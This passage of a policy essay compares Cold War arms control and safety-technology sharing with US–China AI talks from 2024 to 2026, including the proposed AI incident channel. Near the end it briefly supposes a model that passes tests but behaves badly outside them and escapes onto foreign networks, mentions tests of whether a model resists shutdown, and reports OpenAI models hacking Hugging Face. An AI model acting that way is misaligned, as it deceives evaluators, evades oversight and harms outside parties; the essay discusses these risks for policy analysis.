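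The rules didn't cover territorial waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed. The agreement also couldn't make hostile pilots fly carefully. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* describes two Russian attack aircraft flying low and close past an American destroyer in the Baltic in April 2016. Delegations from the two countries had celebrated the agreement's fortieth anniversary together in 2012. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the Naval Historical Foundation expected no such celebration for the fiftieth, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

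### Limits on missiles

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two main SALT agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The speed of the Soviet missile buildup alarmed American officials, while Soviet officials feared American technology. Each side also worried about missile defense, because a country that could shoot down most of an enemy's surviving missiles might be tempted to strike first. Moscow did not accept that reasoning at first. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* reports that when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged Premier Kosygin in 1967 to forgo a race in missile defenses, Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!"

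The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol cut that to one site. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement required inspectors on the ground. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission handled disputes, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported in 1985 that the commission was still producing new agreements.

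Nixon presented the deal to Congress as good for peace, but also promised that no country would ever be stronger than the United States. The Pentagon again made its support conditional, this time on new submarine and bomber programs. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It probably spared both countries an expensive missile defense race, although the Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The SALT I interim agreement was less effective because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, so they added thousands of warheads while the number of launchers hardly changed.

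### When rivals share safety technology

The United States has sometimes gone further and helped a rival make its weapons safer. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that blocks a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code, preventing unauthorized use. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found some of them on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to use such locks too, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech.

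In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with three later ones to explain why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries but not others.

| Country and period | Technology | Contact between weapons experts | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited and short-lived | Withheld |
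| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |

Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is. The first PALs were simple enough that a competent Soviet engineer could work out a design from a general description. By the 1990s the locks used encryption, and engineers built them deep into the warhead. Reproducing such a system takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can't fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None had succeeded from published papers alone, and the successful ones had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

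Passing on tacit knowledge requires engineers to work together, which is risky for both sides when the subject is nuclear weapons. The Americans might reveal how their own warheads worked. The other side might expose its weaknesses, or suspect that an American lock contained a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. Ding argues that regular contact reduces these problems because engineers learn what they can discuss without giving away secrets and come to trust each other's motives.

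Russian and American weapons laboratories had the most contact. Their directors exchanged visits in 1992, when both governments feared that thieves might steal warheads or plutonium in the disorder after the Soviet collapse. A December 1994 agreement let them exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. People who had spent their careers designing weapons to use against each other's countries then worked together on guarding, counting and transporting nuclear material.

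China was interested in PALs in the 1990s, but Washington didn't share them. An exchange program between the two countries' weapons laboratories collapsed after only a few years, around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize one. They paid for less sensitive help, such as fences, sensors and training, but didn't share PALs. They were concerned about the Nonproliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries like Pakistan to make nuclear weapons, while Pakistani officials feared the locks would contain a hidden off switch.

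American contact with Chinese nuclear scientists began earlier than these dates suggest. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, counts roughly five scientific delegations a year in each direction between 1972 and 1977. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who had pushed for the first PALs, gave a talk at Fudan University in 1980. When invited back, he agreed on condition that he could see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he became its first Western visitor. But Agnew went as a private citizen, and most of the early visits concerned basic physics or energy. Friendly relations between physicists were evidently not enough without official work on weapons safety. Hecker, who also once directed Los Alamos, thinks the cooperation still helped make China a responsible nuclear power, and he rejects the common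 American belief that its weapons program succeeded mainly through theft.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of politics. Russia in 1994 was poor, fairly friendly and no longer trying to overtake the United States. Those conditions alone might explain the sharing. The only case from a time of intense rivalry involved information simple enough to put in a speech. Ding's study therefore supports the idea that rivals can share basic safety knowledge, but provides less evidence about whether they can share complex methods while still competing hard.

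### Common security

In the 1960s and 1970s, the superpowers signed agreements that made their rivalry safer, but they did not question the rivalry itself. In 1982 an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme proposed a different approach in a report called *Common Security*. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state; Georgi Arbatov, who advised Soviet leaders on the United States; and Egon Bahr, who had helped design Willy Brandt's policy toward the East. They argued that in the nuclear age no country could make itself safer by making its rival less safe, because a frightened rival might start a war that destroyed both. Each country therefore had to seek security together with its enemy. The argument resembles Jervis's spiral model, applied to policy.

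The Reagan administration took little notice, but the idea reached Moscow, partly through Arbatov. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, told a Communist Party congress the next year that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did and to let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. A year later he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops.

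The Soviet economy was also struggling to support such a large military, and some historians give more credit to Reagan's arms buildup. But economic weakness doesn't fully explain Gorbachev's choice. Khrushchev had refused inspectors because they might have seen how weak his country was, while Gorbachev let them in even though he was in some ways weaker. A plausible reason is that Soviet leaders' beliefs about security had changed.

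### Whether security framing helped

Common security was still a security argument, but it treated nuclear war itself as the threat, whoever started it. Fear of nuclear war also motivated the earlier agreements. Leaders could tell their citizens that a hotline or a test ban protected the country without claiming that the rival had become trustworthy. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked well partly because both navies wanted it. Security framing clearly helped in these cases.

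Officials who thought mainly about staying ahead used security as an argument against agreement. The Joint Chiefs opposed a test ban because it might cost the United States its superiority. Kennedy had to work around that thinking, so he wrote secretly to Khrushchev, and in a speech at American University in June 1963 he told Americans that he didn't want "a Pax Americana enforced on the world by American weapons of war" (Kennedy's *Towards a Strategy of Peace* (1963)). Burr and Montford credit the letters and the speech with breaking the deadlock. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy then won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising to keep developing weapons.

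The two sides negotiated because they feared war, but their fear of falling behind helped determine what they left out. The agreements covered what each military could do without or what the other side could easily observe, and the competition continued elsewhere. The same was true of the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Baruch Plan, which would have required much more, failed. This supports the critics' narrower claim that framing centered on a rival limits cooperation, though it also shows that useful agreements are possible within those limits.

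### How AI compares

*Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) concludes that the superpowers made no serious effort to reduce nuclear risk until the Cuban crisis had frightened them. That is mostly right, but both had paused nuclear testing in late 1958, and they came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. Other crises set the talks back. They lost the chance of a treaty after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and the pause in testing ended during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The Cuban crisis was different because both leaders had come close to a war that neither wanted, and AI has not yet caused a comparable scare.

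Rough equality mattered most for limits on weapons. SALT became possible once Soviet forces had nearly caught up, but the United States was far ahead in missiles when it agreed to the hotline and the test ban. That partly supports Anthropic's view that the United States can negotiate from a large lead. But the American lead also made Khrushchev unwilling to accept inspectors. If China is behind in chips, it has a similar reason to keep foreigners out of its data centers. An agreement that depended on inspections might then become easier to reach as China caught up.

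Limits on AI would also be harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how INF inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can yet show whether a model is dangerous, and researchers disagree about what would count as proof. A trained model is also software, so someone could copy it to another site before inspectors arrived.

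Computing power is easier to count. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the chips used for training much as they track uranium. Developers of frontier models also need enormous data centers that satellites can see, so a limit on the largest training runs might be partly verifiable. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a common argument that AI differs from nuclear weapons because progress happens in small laboratories and computing clusters, but this applies less to frontier models. If the Cold War is a guide, though, developers would respond to a limit by putting more effort into what it didn't cover, such as more efficient training methods or many smaller sites.

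The most important difference may be that private companies build the leading models. The admirals who negotiated in 1972 commanded the ships that would have to follow the rules, but American officials don't run OpenAI's agents. OpenAI itself took months to notice the Medicare breach in Australia. The Accidents Measures Agreement relied on each government knowing what had happened to its own weapons. To make a similar promise about AI, Washington would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to look for serious incidents and report them quickly. Without one, American officials might not learn of an incident in time to use the AI hotline that several people have proposed.

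AI also changes faster than weapons did. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate. ChinaTalk estimates that a new military capability typically took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, while AI gains new capabilities every few months. An agreement tied to a particular capability could be out of date before anyone signed it. Rules about communication have lasted longer than limits on weapons. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the hotline agreement as still in force in January 2020, almost 18 years after the ABM Treaty ended. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in AI, and see confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, as another option.

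Ding's distinction between basic and complex technology also applies to AI safety. A written test for whether a model resists shutdown is a little like McNaughton's speech, since a Chinese lab could use it without American help. Methods for training a model to behave safely are closer to the later PALs, because they require more practical skill. They can also make the model more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which then helped make chatbots successful products. For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures.

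RAND also warns that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now. American and Soviet weapons scientists first measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, six years before the agreement on warhead safety. Strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security, though experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers. After a serious AI accident, the American and Chinese governments might have only days to work out what had happened, and engineers who had never met would struggle to help them.

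## What US–China talks on AI have achieved

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI under both Biden and Trump, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. National-security framing has therefore not prevented cooperation, but in two and a half years the two governments have published only one clear commitment, about nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, but have not publicly explained how either will work.

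| Talks | What the governments wrote down | What officials only said | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate statements, no joint text | More rounds would follow | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | No published rules for carrying it out |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | A new AI dialogue would begin | Talks in New York in September |
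| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an exchange in November and an incident channel | Which dangers these would cover | No published procedures |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Separate accounts, with Xi calling for human control of AI | People must take part in military decisions | Too recent to judge |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI first became a topic at a US–China summit in November 2023. Biden and Xi agreed there to hold talks between their governments, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Afterward the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The two governments planned further rounds but held none before Biden left office in January 2025.

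Neither government explained why the talks stalled. The most likely reason is that the United States wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while China wanted relief from chip controls, which Biden's officials would not negotiate over. An American election was also approaching, and relations were generally poor. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The chip controls can't be the whole explanation, because China resumed talks in 2026 even though the controls were still in force and not up for discussion.

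On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this rule for itself in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The published wording doesn't rule out building AI into nuclear command and control systems, though Bucknall and colleagues describe the two leaders as agreeing not to do so. A president with ten minutes to respond to an attack could rely entirely on an AI system's reading of the radar data and still comply, as long as the president gave the order. Neither country can check whether the other complies.

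### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and a proposal for a new AI dialogue followed. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had put the subject on a more pragmatic footing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would lead to.

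Formal talks apparently began only four months later. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Xinhua's report mentioned AI but not the American proposal. Later that week, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

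The two governments published the results of Xi's visit to Washington on September 26. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers only to AI.

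Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A week after the announcement, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The September agreement therefore probably settled little more than that there would be a channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

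A case that Bessent mentioned to Axios shows why the definition matters. Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Chinese officials would probably call that a security incident, but American officials might see nothing to report, since the data went to an American company and no American lost anything. If each government reports only what threatens itself, the other will not hear about the incidents that matter most to it.

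A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. The September talks addressed this problem for the armed forces, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who said the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

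Economic officials led the talks on both sides. This may have helped, because AI was one item in a trade negotiation that both leaders wanted to succeed. But it also means that another tariff dispute could disrupt the AI talks. And most of the people who would recognize a dangerous AI incident work elsewhere, in companies, testing institutes and intelligence agencies.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

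In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump opposed worldwide rules.

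Bessent gave the most specific news, telling CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

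Bessent's description leaves the scope of the agreement uncertain. As quoted in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A small drone that picks its own target and fires would break the first rule but not the second. This difference matters in practice because armies in Ukraine already use such drones, and the Pentagon quarreled with Anthropic in February partly over autonomous weapons. Because the agreement is not in writing, officers in both countries can assume whichever version they prefer.

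There seems to have been no separate public round of the dialogue in November. In September, the Korea Times guessed that the promised exchange would be the leaders' meeting. If that was right, the specialists who would have to define an incident either have not started work or are working without announcing it.

### Which framing the successes used

All the agreements so far concern dangers that both governments face. The Lima statement deals with the risk that a machine might start a nuclear war. Bessent said the September talks covered AI agents that nobody controls, and private groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also spoke of jointly preventing misuse (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). In New York, Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision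 of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). These are security arguments in which neither country presents the other as the threat.

In Geneva, the two sides complained about each other's conduct and produced no joint text. Six months later in Lima, with the same presidents in office and the same chip controls in place, they agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. This suggests that the subject affected the outcome more than the general state of relations did. The comparison is rough, because Geneva was a first meeting between officials and Lima was a meeting of leaders.

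Hostile public language did not prevent the September agreement, which came within two weeks of Trump's talk of winning and the Global Times' attacks on Amodei's essay. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that talk of a race rules out cooperation. A critic could answer that trade explains the agreement. Both leaders wanted a successful visit, and China's list included AI alongside counter-narcotics work and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo.

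Rivalry had a clearer effect on what the agreements left out. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two sides therefore never seriously discussed limits on development, and Greer had already excluded chips. This supports the critics' narrower claim that a government worried about its lead will cooperate only where that lead isn't at stake.

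Some American resistance, however, had causes other than the rivalry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He would presumably object to a world regulator even if China had no AI industry. Trump also doubted the danger from AI.

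It is harder to say what China would have accepted. Standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which sounds more cooperative but committed him to nothing. Beijing gains from looking like the responsible power. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Washington has not tested Xi's statement by making a real offer to limit development.

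The Lima commitment on nuclear command is the clearest the talks have produced, and also the narrowest. It was easy to write because neither government wanted a machine to launch its missiles, no company had to change a product, and there was nothing to inspect. An agreement on AI incidents would be much harder to write as precisely, since it would cover private developers and open models that anyone can download. It would also be more useful, because a good definition of an incident would require both countries to start looking for things they now miss, whereas the Lima commitment probably changed very little about what either country does.

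### Which technical work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities and policy institutes, asked which kinds of AI safety research two rivals could do together without helping each other too much. They considered four risks. Joint work might make the world's most advanced AI more capable, or help the rival catch up. It might also reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a hostile partner plant a back door in shared software. They then assessed four areas against these risks.

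| Area | Example | Main worry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries push standards that favor their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | A partner reuses it to build more capable models | Higher |
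| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons | Higher |

Protocols carry little risk of leaking capabilities because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is also fairly safe, because a verifier only confirms or refutes a claim the developer has already made, while an evaluator tries to discover something new about a model, such as what data its developer used. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would not make anyone's model better. Some verification methods are riskier, since a mathematical check of a model's behavior could reveal properties its developer didn't know about.

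A country that helped design verification equipment could also hide a flaw in it and then pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with cameras limited to an agreed resolution, so that inspectors could see enough to check a claim and no more.

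Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same chips and software can serve almost any purpose. But the added risk may be small where similar tools are already widely available, and each partner in a shared system could notice if the other made a sudden advance.

The paper sorts joint work into two broad groups rather than ranking it strictly, and it relies on the researchers' judgment, not a count of past leaks. It also doesn't compare benefits. Evaluations are in the harder group, but a shared test for dangerous behavior might prevent more harm than a dozen protocols. Even so, the paper is useful for assessing the official talks. The incident channel lacks a common definition, and writing one is among the safest kinds of joint work that Bucknall and colleagues identify. Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices falls between the two groups. Officials could safely describe when a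 company should test and who should see the results, but they could not hand over the tests for cyber capabilities, because the June executive order classified that benchmark.

The researchers also distinguish coordination, in which governments state common aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Nothing in the official US–China record goes beyond coordination. Scientists have collaborated on their own, and in 2017 Chinese researchers overtook British ones as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author.

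### How much to ask for

People who favor talks disagree about how much the two countries should exchange. A proposal in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls for an AI incidents hotline. RAND's 2025 paper on engagement recommends discussing incident reporting and risk management without spreading technology. A Brookings proposal of July 2026 would add a modest technical exchange. The R Street Institute advises Washington to hold talks without signing an agreement. Others want much more. The 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September asked for a formal agreement with verification. That month Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises and a global alert system.

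Suppose a Chinese lab finds that its new model passes tests but behaves badly outside them. Beijing could use a hotline to warn Washington once the model had escaped onto foreign networks. Under RAND's approach, the two governments would already have compared their rules on what a lab must do after such a discovery. A technical exchange might let engineers compare ways of detecting the behavior before release. A formal agreement could require both countries to keep such models off the market, and would need a way to verify compliance.

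The more modest designs don't rule out the more ambitious ones, and a hotline works better if the officials using it have compared procedures beforehand. RAND's limit on technical content seems sensible for methods that also make models more capable, but too strict for simple tests, such as checking whether a model resists shutdown.

R Street's advice is strongest for limits on frontier development. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its program, and a promise to stop training powerful models would be about as hard to check. The advice is weaker for narrow rules, such as the detailed written rules on incidents at sea that let American and Soviet captains know what the other side expected of them. The spoken understanding from Shenzhen shows the problem with signing nothing, since even the official who announced it described it in two different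 ways. For an incident channel, a page listing what to report and whom to call would help both countries and give away very little.

### Safety without trust

A government can want its rival's technology to be safe without trusting the rival. Kennedy's officials told the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons because they wanted Soviet weapons to be safer, and Bessent's reasoning about Chinese AI models is similar. He described them as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and available anywhere in the world. A terrorist could use one against either country, so Americans would be safer if Chinese developers added safeguards.

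The two countries depend on each other. Clement Delangue, head of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, told the Security Council how the company had defended itself when OpenAI's models hacked it in the summer of 2026. It first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese one. A hidden flaw in that model would have harmed a company outside China.

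The main objection to helping China with AI safety is that safer AI is often more useful. A Chinese general will rely more on a system that does what officers ask, so American help with reliability could strengthen China's armed forces. This is a good reason to be selective about what help to give. A better method for making drones follow orders would plainly give an army an advantage, but removing knowledge about pathogens from a model's training data protects everyone without doing so.

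Distrust also affects what form help should take. Chinese engineers might suspect a trap in safety software from an American agency, just as Pakistani officials feared that American locks for nuclear weapons would contain an off switch. With a published test, the engineers could inspect it themselves and run it on their own models. Washington could provide such tests without a summit or a signed agreement with Beijing, but the American center that used to publish its research on testing stopped doing so in June.
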